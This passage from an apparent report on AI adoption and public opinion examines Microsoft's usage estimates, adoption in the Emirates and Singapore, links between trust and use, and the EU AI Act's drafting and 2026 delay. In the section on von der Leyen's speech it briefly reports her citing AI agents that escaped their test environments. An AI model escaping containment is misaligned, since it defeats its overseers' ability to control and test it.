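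The United Arab Emirates and Singapore don't clearly show that trust comes before use. Most Singaporeans are nervous about AI, and Saudi Arabia has about as much trust in AI as the Emirates but less than half the use. Studies of individuals suggest that trust and use can each affect the other, and that employers and easy access also matter a lot.

### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft doesn't ask people whether they use AI. It starts from Windows computers whose owners share usage data and counts how many of them visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how they get from there to a whole population:

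1. They take the share of Microsoft users who use AI, leaving out people who use their computer for less than 90 minutes a month.
2. They multiply it by an estimate of the share of working-age people (15 to 64) who have a computer or tablet. This gives AI use on computers.
3. They scale that up for phones, using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.
4. They add the two and subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

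The last step assumes that using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are unrelated. Suppose that in one country 40% of people use AI on a computer and 40% on a phone. The method puts the overlap at 40% of 40%, or 16%, and the total at 64%. But someone who uses ChatGPT at work is surely more likely than others to have it on their phone. If the two groups were the same people, the true total would be 40%. In a second country with 10% on each device, the method gives 19%, and the true total could be as low as 10%. The method could therefore overstate use by up to 24 points in the first country and 9 in the second, which could exaggerate the leaders' advantage. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may raise their estimates slightly.

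The phone step is a particular problem in the Emirates, where many residents are construction workers, drivers or domestic workers who have a phone but no computer. The method in effect assumes that phone users are as likely to use AI as computer users are, but its data cover only computer users.

Misra and colleagues blend the local figure with the global average in countries where few users share their data, particularly in parts of Europe. If a country's users share data at half the average rate, 40% of its Microsoft users use AI, and the global average is 20%, the blended figure is 30%. Some European countries may therefore look closer to the world average than they are.

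AI use is even harder to measure in China. Microsoft has only partial data there, as it does in Russia and Iran, and its method relies on data from Windows computers, which suits it badly to a country where so much of online life happens in phone apps. A low estimate for China is therefore not evidence that the country's high trust in AI has failed to lead to use.

Surveys provide a rough check on Microsoft's estimates. Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, while Microsoft's estimate for that quarter was 31.3% of working-age people. Pew included people over 64, who use chatbots least, so its figure should have been lower. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, since a person who opens a chatbot twice a year might tell Pew that they use it. But a gap of 18 points suggests that Microsoft's percentages are unreliable, and that its rankings and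 its trends within a country are more useful.

### The figures up to mid-2026

Microsoft's latest edition, released on 21 September 2026, covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The second-quarter figures for the Emirates, Singapore and the world come from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), and the American figure comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

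| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI (%) | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

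Ireland was third in the latest edition, at 49.9%, so there is a large drop after the first two countries.

Microsoft reports that the gap in AI use between the richer North and the poorer South widened from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6 in mid-2026. But use in the North has been between 1.7 and 1.8 times use in the South in every edition of its report. Use is therefore growing at about the same rate in both regions from different starting points, which is a milder problem than slower growth in the South would be.

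### What the two governments did

| | United Arab Emirates | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | 2017, along with the world's first minister for AI | 2019, revised in 2023; the wider Smart Nation 2.0 plan followed in 2024 |
| Public services and procurement | In January 2025, Abu Dhabi announced a plan to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) by 2027 on digital government built around AI | Civil servants have had a government chatbot, Pair, since 2023 |
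| Schools | AI became a subject from kindergarten to the final year in state schools in autumn 2025 | Short optional AI courses began in primary and secondary schools in 2025 |
| Rules | Guidelines, and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision | Voluntary governance frameworks from 2019, with a version for generative AI in 2024 |

Training is a large part of the Emirati effort. *Microsoft AI Diffusion Report highlights the UAE's continued progress in AI adoption*, a Microsoft press release carried by Zawya, gives a target of one million learners by 2027, including 250,000 students and educators and 55,000 government employees. *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*, from Middle East AI News, mentions an AI summer camp that has run for seven years.

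Microsoft credits this early start for the country's lead. It says that Emiratis trusted AI because they had seen it in public services for five years before ChatGPT arrived, and that this trust shows in Edelman's 2025 survey, where 67% of people in the Emirates trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

The 2017 strategy came early enough to have had this effect, but much of what followed did not. AI use in the Emirates had already reached 59.4% before AI became a school subject, and Microsoft doesn't count anyone under 15. Most of the training targets are still in the future. There also seems to be no comparable measure of Emirati trust from before 2017, so nobody can say whether the strategy raised it. A country can evidently have high trust without Emirati policies or Emirati levels of use. In the same Edelman survey, trust was higher in Thailand (73%), which had no minister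 for AI, and Microsoft estimates that only 12.4% of working-age Thais used AI in early 2026.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in praising the Emirates. In 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and it sells cloud services to the Abu Dhabi government.

### Singapore: nervous users who trust the state

Singapore is the more interesting case because its people express so much worry about AI. In the Melbourne study, half of Singaporeans were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 65% of people in the Emirates. ISCA's *Attitude Toward AI Use*, which draws on the Ipsos surveys, reports that 58% of Singaporeans felt anxious about AI in both 2025 and 2026. Yet 81% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly in 2025.

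If 58% of Singaporeans were nervous in spring 2026 and 81% trusted the government, at least 39% were nervous but still trusted the government. If 63.4% used AI, at least a fifth of Singaporeans were nervous users, or about one user in three. The second estimate is rougher because it combines a survey with Microsoft's data.

Singaporeans trust companies much less than they trust the state. Campaign Asia's *Singapore’s AI optimism highest globally but AI-powered customer service is failing* reports a survey of 1,500 consumers in Singapore by the software company Qualtrics, in which 68% expected AI to benefit society but only 40% trusted companies to use it responsibly.

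Nervous people may use AI because they expect the government to step in if something goes wrong, much as Ding and colleagues suggested for China. If so, trust in the government to regulate AI would matter more for adoption than trust in AI itself. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with national totals. Testing it would require comparing AI use between nervous Singaporeans who trust the government and those who don't. High trust in the government to regulate AI doesn't always accompany high use. In Indonesia, 76% had that trust, but the country was outside Microsoft's top 30 in late 2025, which means that fewer than 26.5% used AI.

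*Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, takes the more common view that trust comes before use. It reports serious public concern about harm from AI, attributes this concern to uncertainty and a lack of knowledge, and warns that "trust deficits" may keep the country from AI's full potential. The warning may be right about careful or demanding uses, such as handing over medical decisions. But it came late as a forecast of whether people would use chatbots at all, since Singapore already ranked second in the world for AI use.

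Opinion data from both countries also need some caution because some respondents may prefer not to criticise official policy. Most people in the Emirates are foreigners whose right to stay depends on the state, and one party has governed Singapore since before independence. This reluctance could inflate the 81%, but it makes the 58% more believable, since people wary of criticising policy would be less likely to admit to nervousness about a technology the government is promoting.

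### Wealth, foreign workers and the neighbours

Richer countries tend to use more AI. Misra and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.83 between output per person and their estimates of AI use. But they put most high-income countries between 25% and 45% and single out the Emirates and Singapore as outliers, so wealth alone doesn't explain rates of 60 or 70%.

Both countries also depend on foreign workers, who make up about nine in ten residents of the Emirates and about three in ten people in Singapore. Migration brings in young engineers, bankers and consultants, who use chatbots most, but also labourers and domestic workers, who have less use for them at work. Its net effect could be to raise or lower the share of people who use AI.

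Qatar is a good comparison because it is about as rich as the Emirates and has nearly as large a share of foreigners. Its rate in early 2026 was 41.8%. Saudi Arabia, which is somewhat less rich and has a larger population of its own citizens, was at 26.2% in late 2025. Wealth and migration might explain why the Emirates are ahead of Germany, but they don't explain the gap of nearly 30 points with Qatar. Qatar and Saudi Arabia also have national AI strategies, published in 2019 and 2020, so having a strategy doesn't explain the gap either. How well a government carries out its strategy might explain it, but that is difficult to measure without looking at the results first.

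Language may help explain high AI use in Singapore and the Emirates, since English is the common working language in both and chatbots worked best in English from the beginning. South Korea's usage rate rose from 25.9% in early 2025 to 40.6% in mid-2026, which Microsoft attributes partly to models that became much better at Korean, along with government policy and a craze for AI-made cartoon images. Nervousness about AI stayed at 40% there throughout, so a better product seems to have attracted millions of users without first reducing their nervousness. English can't be the only factor, because the United States ranks 21st in usage.

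### Trust and use in ten countries

The next table compares willingness to trust AI systems, from Gillespie and colleagues, with Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025. The South African estimate comes from IT-Online, and the Japanese estimate is calculated from Microsoft's later figure and the increase Microsoft reports.

| Country | Willing to trust AI systems (%, online panels, Nov 2024–Jan 2025) | Use generative AI (% of ages 15–64, July–Dec 2025) |
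|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 65 | 64.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 62 | 26.2 |
| South Africa | 62 | 21.1 |
| Norway | 54 | 46.4 |
| Singapore | 50 | 60.9 |
| South Korea | 44 | 30.7 |
| Britain | 42 | 38.9 |
| United States | 41 | 28.3 |
| Germany | 32 | 28.6 |
| Japan | 28 | 19.1 |

Across all ten countries, the correlation between trust and use is a weak 0.41, and even that depends on including only one poorer country, South Africa. India (where 76% were willing to trust AI), Nigeria (79%) and Brazil (55%) were all outside Microsoft's top 30, so fewer than 26.5% of people in each used it. If use in each were at the Global South's average of 14.1%, the correlation across the 13 countries would be about −0.1. Overall, more trusting countries don't use AI more.

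The correlation between trust and use changes when countries are split by income. It is 0.63 among the nine high-income countries in the table, but the available data show no sign of a positive link among the poorer countries. South Africans were less trusting than Nigerians, yet South Africa's rate of AI use was well above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, which was below 13% in mid-2025.

In poorer countries, the cost of devices and data probably determines who can use AI, whatever people think of it. Attitudes can affect use more where nearly everyone can afford to try a chatbot. Pooling richer and poorer countries hides this effect because the poorer countries combine high trust with low use.

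But with only nine countries, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. It also depends heavily on which countries are included. Without Saudi Arabia it would be 0.89, and without the Emirates and Singapore 0.44. Since Microsoft's method may exaggerate AI use in those two leaders, the lower figure deserves some weight. Even a solid correlation among rich countries wouldn't show whether trust or use came first.

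### What happens to people who start using AI

Technology companies often say that use creates optimism. In January 2025 Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that attitudes were "trending more positive" as use grew. He based this on a survey of 21,000 people in 21 countries that Ipsos ran with Google. Walker (2025) reported in *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* that use had risen ten points in a year to 48%, while the share of people more excited than concerned had risen from 50% to 57%.

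Google, which sells AI, paid for this survey and quickly drew a conclusion that suits its interests. The numbers may be accurate, but like Pew's yearly American figures, these totals don't show how the new users' own views changed. The pattern also doesn't appear in Ipsos's own yearly survey, where excitement fell by one point and nervousness rose by three between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In Germany, the optimism that Ipsos measures fell sharply between spring 2025 and spring 2026, while Microsoft's estimate of use rose from 26.5% to 31.1%. Use has also grown in the United States without reducing concern, though in Japan, use of chatbot brands and trust in them rose together.

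Studies that follow individuals, or give some of them access at random, are more informative. Few of them measure trust directly.

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports the best-known access experiment. Noy and Zhang gave 453 American professionals, such as marketers and consultants, two writing tasks from their own line of work. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half had to sign up for ChatGPT and could use it for the second. This group finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Two weeks later they were twice as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT in their jobs, and after two months they were 1.6 times as likely.

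So one session of under an hour led to lasting use, with no campaign to build trust beforehand. The working-paper version also reported that the session raised both excitement and concern about automation. This is the clearest experimental evidence against the idea that experience reassures people, and it matches the many surveys in which the same person is both hopeful and worried. The study has limits. It took place in early 2023, when most participants had never tried a chatbot. The participants were educated freelancers and employees who take online studies for money, and the researchers didn't ask about willingness to rely on AI.

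Reliance seems to grow with practice in at least one workplace. For *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. At first, experienced agents followed about 30% of the suggestions, against 37% for new recruits. Both groups followed more of them over time, and the experienced agents caught up after about five months.

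Trust here was measured by behaviour, which many researchers would prefer to a survey answer, and it rose after agents began using the assistant. The company decided who got the assistant and when, so the agents weren't a self-selected group of enthusiasts. But an agent under time pressure might click on a suggestion because it's quick, and the suggestions may also have improved. Agents could also check every reply against the customer's reaction. People who ask a chatbot about their health or the news rarely get such clear feedback, so their trust could grow without being deserved, or fail to grow when it should.

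There is also some evidence that trust affects use. Polyportis (2024), in *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 222 Dutch students twice, eight months apart. ChatGPT use fell over that time, and changes in a student's trust predicted changes in their use. This fits the idea that losing trust makes people stop, but both changes happened between the same two surveys, so a student might equally have stopped using ChatGPT for some other reason and then come to trust it less. A third survey and a larger sample would have helped. To settle the question, a study would need to test whether trust in one year predicts who starts using AI in the next, and no large national panel seems to have published that comparison.

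The best evidence on what besides trust gets people to start using AI comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to government records. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them for work, compared with 47% where employers didn't. Employers didn't decide at random whether to encourage use, and firms with keen staff may be more likely to do it, so the full 36-point gap can't be attributed to encouragement. Still, the gap is large for people in the same occupations and country, with the same news and laws.

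In an earlier Danish study, the same two economists showed a random group of workers expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own jobs. The estimates changed what the workers believed about the tool but had little effect on whether they used it. Many of those who didn't use it said that their employer restricted chatbots or that they needed training first. An employer can remove both obstacles without increasing trust in AI, and so can a government that employs or trains a large part of the workforce, as the Emirates and Singapore do.

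## The European Union: whether public worry leads to regulation

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of whether public worry leads to strict laws, since no other group of democracies has passed such a broad AI law. The evidence gives this idea little support. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Europeans also aren't unusually worried about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 35% of people were mainly concerned about AI in the nine EU countries they surveyed in 2025, compared with 34% across all 25 countries surveyed. Americans, Australians and Canadians were clearly more worried, but none of their countries had a general national AI law at the time.

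### The Act's dates beside the polls

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or keep a machine safe. Providers of chatbots and deepfake tools mainly have to disclose the use of AI, and the Act places no special duties on most other systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

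The dates from 2025 onwards come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, interviews probability samples of people, mostly face to face.

| Date | The law | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | | Eurobarometer: 61% have a positive view of robots and AI, and 88% say they require careful management |
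| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| Nov–Dec 2021 | | Ipsos, online panels: 31% in France and 37% in Germany say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (United States 35%, Canada 32%) |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position, six days after ChatGPT's release | |
| June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its position | |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a political agreement | |
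| Apr–May 2024 | | Eurobarometer: more than 60% view robots and AI at work positively, and 84% say they require careful management |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| February 2025 | Bans apply | Pew, Jan–Apr 2025: from 29% (Germany) to 50% (Italy) mainly concerned |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | |
| May 2026 | EU adopts changes that delay parts of the Act | Ipsos, Mar–Apr 2026: 37% in Germany say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, down from 49% a year earlier |
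| August 2026 | Most other rules apply | |
| Dec 2027 and Aug 2028 | High-risk rules apply, in two stages | |

The 2017 and 2024 Eurobarometer surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, had nearly the same results. The comparison is imperfect because the 2017 survey asked about robots and AI in general and still included Britain, while the 2024 survey asked about the workplace. Other surveys suggest that people did become more worried. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, five of them in the EU, the share of people who felt worried about AI rose by 13 percentage points. But people wanted some kind of control over AI long before that increase.

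The 88% agreement in 2017 is weak evidence that public opinion produced the Act, because Americans gave much the same answer and only the EU wrote a general law. Zhang and Dafoe put a similar statement to 2,000 Americans in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), and 82% agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed. The statement was also easy to agree with, because "careful management" could mean almost anything.

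### What shaped the text

The political push for AI legislation began in July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, who needed the European Parliament's votes to become Commission president, promised to propose a law within her first 100 days. She published a policy paper in that time and the draft law a year later.

Several features of the AI Act did not depend on public worry. Much of the draft came from the way the EU already regulates products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The law states general requirements, European standards bodies work out the technical details, and the manufacturer checks the product and puts a CE mark on it. The Act does the same for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows the official standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirements unless they find otherwise. The Act's main legal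 basis is the EU's power to keep trade flowing between its members, and one aim was to avoid 27 different national AI laws.

Fundamental-rights law accounts for much of the rest. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy and forbids discrimination, so the Act's bans and its rules for high-risk systems concentrate on policing, hiring, credit and welfare. The Parliament added a requirement that public bodies and some companies assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before they use it.

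Ordinary people could take part directly in the Commission's 2020 public consultation, which drew 1,215 responses, including 406 from individuals and 352 from businesses and their associations. About 42% of respondents wanted a new legal framework, and only 3% thought existing law was fully sufficient. These results are very weak evidence of what Europeans wanted, because respondents chose themselves and only 406 individuals responded, out of a population of about 450 million.

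General-purpose models forced the largest change. The 2021 draft assigned each system to a risk level according to its intended use, and a model that can write poems, code and medical advice has no single intended use. France, which then chaired the meetings of national governments, proposed rules for such systems in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament wrote much more specific duties. Public worry grew in the same months and may have contributed, but legislators were also trying the chatbot and reading the news themselves, so ChatGPT may have caused the worry and the new duties independently.

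Companies lobbied for lighter rules. *Time* magazine later reported that OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including those of Siemens and Renault, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. France, Germany and Italy then argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were hoping to compete with OpenAI. The final text kept binding duties but made them fairly light for most models, with heavier ones for models trained using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Lobbying therefore seems to have weakened the rules on general-purpose models but not prevented them.

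### The delay of 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to delay and simplify the Act. The European Parliament says it and the national governments adopted the package on 29 May 2026. The package postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

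One official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. This makes compliance harder, because a company without a standard has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" requires. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, reports that the Omnibus also reduces duties for smaller organisations and adds restrictions on AI that produces intimate deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

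Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus went too far or not far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the Commission has worked with the technology industry to deregulate. His charge is compatible with the official explanation, since missing standards would give companies a good argument for a delay they wanted anyway.

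Opinion polls seem to have played little part in the dispute. Supporters talked about competitiveness and paperwork. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, Commission president von der Leyen (2026) says that 12 omnibus proposals, which cover far more than AI, save about €17 billion a year. Opponents talked about rights and lobbying. In Germany, the EU's largest country, optimism about AI fell sharply in the year before the vote. Judging by Germany alone, the law should have become stricter if it was following public worry.

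### Von der Leyen's support for slower development

In the same speech, on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), the EU will invite the leading AI companies to discuss how public authorities can help them do this. Von der Leyen also promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and early warnings.

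Von der Leyen's stated reasons had more to do with experts and incidents than with voters. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she pointed to AI agents that had escaped their test environments and to chief executives who say "it is time to slow down". She argued that if developers were clear about this, politicians should be too. The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one campaigner complained that she had copied his rhetoric almost entirely.

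Politicians can follow public opinion without mentioning it, and early in the speech von der Leyen did say that the speed of technological change was affecting people's jobs and livelihoods. But Europe also has an economic reason to prefer slower AI development. Most of the companies that would have to slow down are American, and von der Leyen said Europe doesn't need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it.

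So far the call has not committed anyone to action. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed her directness but told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacks clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Her firmest plans concerned children. A proposed EU Kids Act would keep children under 13 off social media, and its restrictions should also cover AI chatbots.

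### What rules people would choose

Most polls cover only whether people think AI needs regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also asked what kind it needs. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries, using online panels balanced by age, gender and education.

Respondents first rated how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then took part in a conjoint experiment, in which they compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. Every proposal had an aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), an author (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international). These features were combined at random, so the researchers could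 work out how much each one added to a proposal's appeal.

The table sets the results beside the trust figures from Gillespie and colleagues.

| Country | Willing to trust AI systems (%, online panels, Nov 2024–Jan 2025) | "AI requires regulation" (mean from 1 to 7, Dec 2025) | Preferred aim | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 68 | 5.59 | no clear preference | government | national |
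| Britain | 42 | 5.54 | safety | government | international |
| United States | 41 | 5.40 | safety | government | no clear preference |
| Germany | 32 | 5.30 | safety | government | international |
| Brazil | 55 | 5.28 | safety | firms, slightly | international |
| South Africa | 62 | 5.07 | safety | no clear preference | international |
| India | 76 | 4.77 | safety, weakly | no clear preference | international |

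Average agreement that AI needs regulation was above the neutral score of 4 in every country. It was slightly higher among Americans and Britons than among Germans, although only the Germans live under a general AI law. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach is closest to what people prefer and that the American approach is furthest from it, even when compared only with what Americans prefer. Germany was the only EU country in the study, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in the rest of the EU, but they show that similar preferences can exist under very different laws.

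China has the highest support for regulation in the table and the second-highest trust in AI. People can trust a technology and still want it regulated. Airline passengers, for example, trust planes but also want them inspected, and part of their trust may depend on the inspections. In the other six countries, support for regulation tends to be lower where trust is higher (a correlation of about −0.86). Adding China weakens the correlation to −0.5, and with so few countries neither figure is reliable. China's score for regulation may also be a little too high, because Chinese respondents rated every proposal more favourably than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attribute to answering style.

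Careless answers could have lowered India's score, but India and South Africa still have the lowest support if we assume that everyone who failed the survey's trap question was clicking at random and remove them. To pass, respondents had to ignore the question and tick two particular boxes, and 53% of Indians failed, compared with 39% overall. Someone who clicks at random will average about 4, which lowers the mean.

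In the conjoint experiment, the aim of the rules mattered most. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time. The effects of who writes the rules and at what level were about a quarter as large.

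A 60–40 split is a clear but not overwhelming preference, and many people probably didn't hold it strongly. Respondents chose the proposal listed first 56% of the time, regardless of its content. This doesn't bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many respondents were unsure. On average, people supported even the less popular options, including rules written by technology firms.

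People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly favoured safety more strongly. So worry shapes which laws people want, even if governments don't always pass them. Support for regulation also rose with knowledge of AI, but was not clearly linked to trust in government or in technology firms.

In a 2023 American survey, by contrast, people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies and AI systems were less likely to (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025). The results probably differ because the questions were different. Someone who trusts AI can easily agree that it needs rules but has good reason to oppose a ban.

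### The EU's reputation as a regulator

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the public is more likely to trust laws that match its preferences. Their survey didn't test this, and trust in a regulator could also come first and lead people to accept whatever it decides.

In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, while 55% trusted their own country. The AI Act probably doesn't explain much of the EU's lead over the United States and China, because only its bans had started to apply when Pew did its interviews, and most of those affect things that few people come across. Trust in the EU was also nearly as high where its laws don't apply. Poushter and colleagues report a median of 54% in the nine member states surveyed and 48% elsewhere.

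Trust in the EU to regulate AI also varied widely among countries under the same law. It was highest in Germany and the Netherlands and lowest in France, Greece, Italy and Poland. People's general opinion of the EU explains more than the law does. Those with a favourable view of the EU were more likely to trust it on AI, and supporters of right-wing populist parties were less likely to. Favourable views also went with trust in the other powers. In Indonesia and South Africa, people viewed China more favourably than the United States and trusted it more to regulate AI.

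In 2026, a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, The News International reports. Nine of the 25 countries in the 2025 figures were EU members, but the seven in 2026 can't have included any, because every EU member is a high-income country. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that trust in China rose from 27% to 43% in a year or that trust in the EU collapsed. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN presented China's lead as a result from 12 countries and regions, still far fewer than the 37 countries in the whole survey.

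Some real change is likely, though. By July 2026, people in most of the countries Pew surveyed viewed China more positively than the United States (Miner, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*). Pew's Moira Fagan thinks this probably affects trust on AI as well. If so, the answers depend more on foreign policy than on China's or the EU's AI rules.

### Experiments on whether rules raise trust

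The closest precedent for the AI Act is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Did the GDPR Increase Trust in Data Collectors?* (2021), Bauer and colleagues surveyed the same Germans before and after that date, and also ran an experiment in which a randomly chosen group read about the law. They found no evidence from either method that the GDPR had increased trust in the organisations that collect people's data.

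This is better evidence than any cross-country comparison, since it combines a panel study with random assignment. But it covers only one country and a short period, and trust might grow slowly as people see companies pay fines. Still, few laws have been as visible as the GDPR, which led companies to email people privacy notices for weeks. If it didn't raise trust, a law about technical documentation for hiring software may not either.

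A label on the product itself seems to work better. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased trust and willingness to use it. The effect was larger for high-stakes uses. The study also interviewed 12 people and found that labels could ease worries about data protection more readily than worries about how well the system works.

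The people surveyed judged descriptions of AI systems with the label in front of them. In real life, the CE mark will show that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act. Most Europeans already own dozens of products with this mark, such as chargers and toys, and never look at it. For most high-risk uses, the company checks its own system, and people might trust the mark less if they knew that.

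The Act's requirement to label certain AI-made content could even lower trust. In experiments with nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labeled as AI-written as less accurate, even if the headlines were true and written by a human. This isn't necessarily a failure for a regulator, because labels are supposed to make people more careful with unreliable content. But in these experiments, they also made people more careful with reliable content.

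The effect of regulation on trust may depend largely on whether people know the rules exist. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* finds that awareness of AI policies appears to influence how legitimate people think the use of AI is. Researchers could test whether the law affects trust by surveying the same people in Germany and in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, before and after the high-risk rules start in December 2027. If trust rose by six points in Germany and five in Switzerland, the law would account for only about one point. This comparison could understate the law's effect, because companies may sell the same improved products in Switzerland.

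### When governments follow opinion

Political scientists have studied the link between opinion and policy for decades, mostly in the United States. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. Policy matched opinion more often when the shift was large and the issue was prominent.

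*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that business usually gets its way on technical subjects that voters ignore and loses this advantage once they start paying attention. The Omnibus fits this well. It delayed duties on risk management and record-keeping, which hardly anyone outside the industry follows, but banned AI tools for making intimate deepfakes a few months after a scandal in which people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. General worry about AI may have little effect until people connect it to something they can picture, as they have with data centers in the United States.

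Wealthier people may also have more influence on policy. Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 American policy questions and, after accounting for the influence of rich people and organised interest groups, found that average citizens' views had almost no effect of their own. Critics reply that the rich and the middle class agree on most issues, so their influence is very hard to separate. On AI, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs gave safety somewhat less priority over innovation than others did, though they also supported government authority more. If politicians listen mainly to people like these, AI law will favour innovation somewhat more than the average voter would like.

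The link between public worry and regulation is more complicated in the EU because voters don't elect the Commission directly and national governments share power with the Parliament. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017) found that governments were more likely to oppose proposals for extending the EU's powers when their voters were sceptical of the EU. Europeans' views of the EU could therefore matter as much as their views of AI for a law like the AI Act.

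Laws can also change how much regulation people want. In Wlezien's "thermostatic" model, first published in 1995, the public wants more of a policy when there is too little and less once the government has acted. Germans may be slightly less insistent than Britons that AI needs regulation partly because they already have some. A single survey can't separate this from the simpler explanation that Britons are more worried. To do that, pollsters would need to ask people every year whether their country regulates AI too much or too little, starting before the law takes effect. They still have a year to start before the EU's high-risk rules take effect.

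## What predicts attitudes across countries: values and trust in institutions

Among individuals in 24 countries, the best predictor of a favourable view of AI is the belief that science and technology make the world better. People who trust institutions also tend to view AI favourably, but this link is less consistent. But in national averages, the countries most optimistic about science aren't the most favourable to AI, and surveys give conflicting results on whether countries that trust their institutions also trust AI.

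These results come from studies that asked thousands of people in many countries the same questions and fit the same statistical model to all the responses. Comparing two countries, such as Japan and South Korea, can rule out a simple explanation but rarely confirms one, because any two countries differ in too many ways.

### One model for 24 countries

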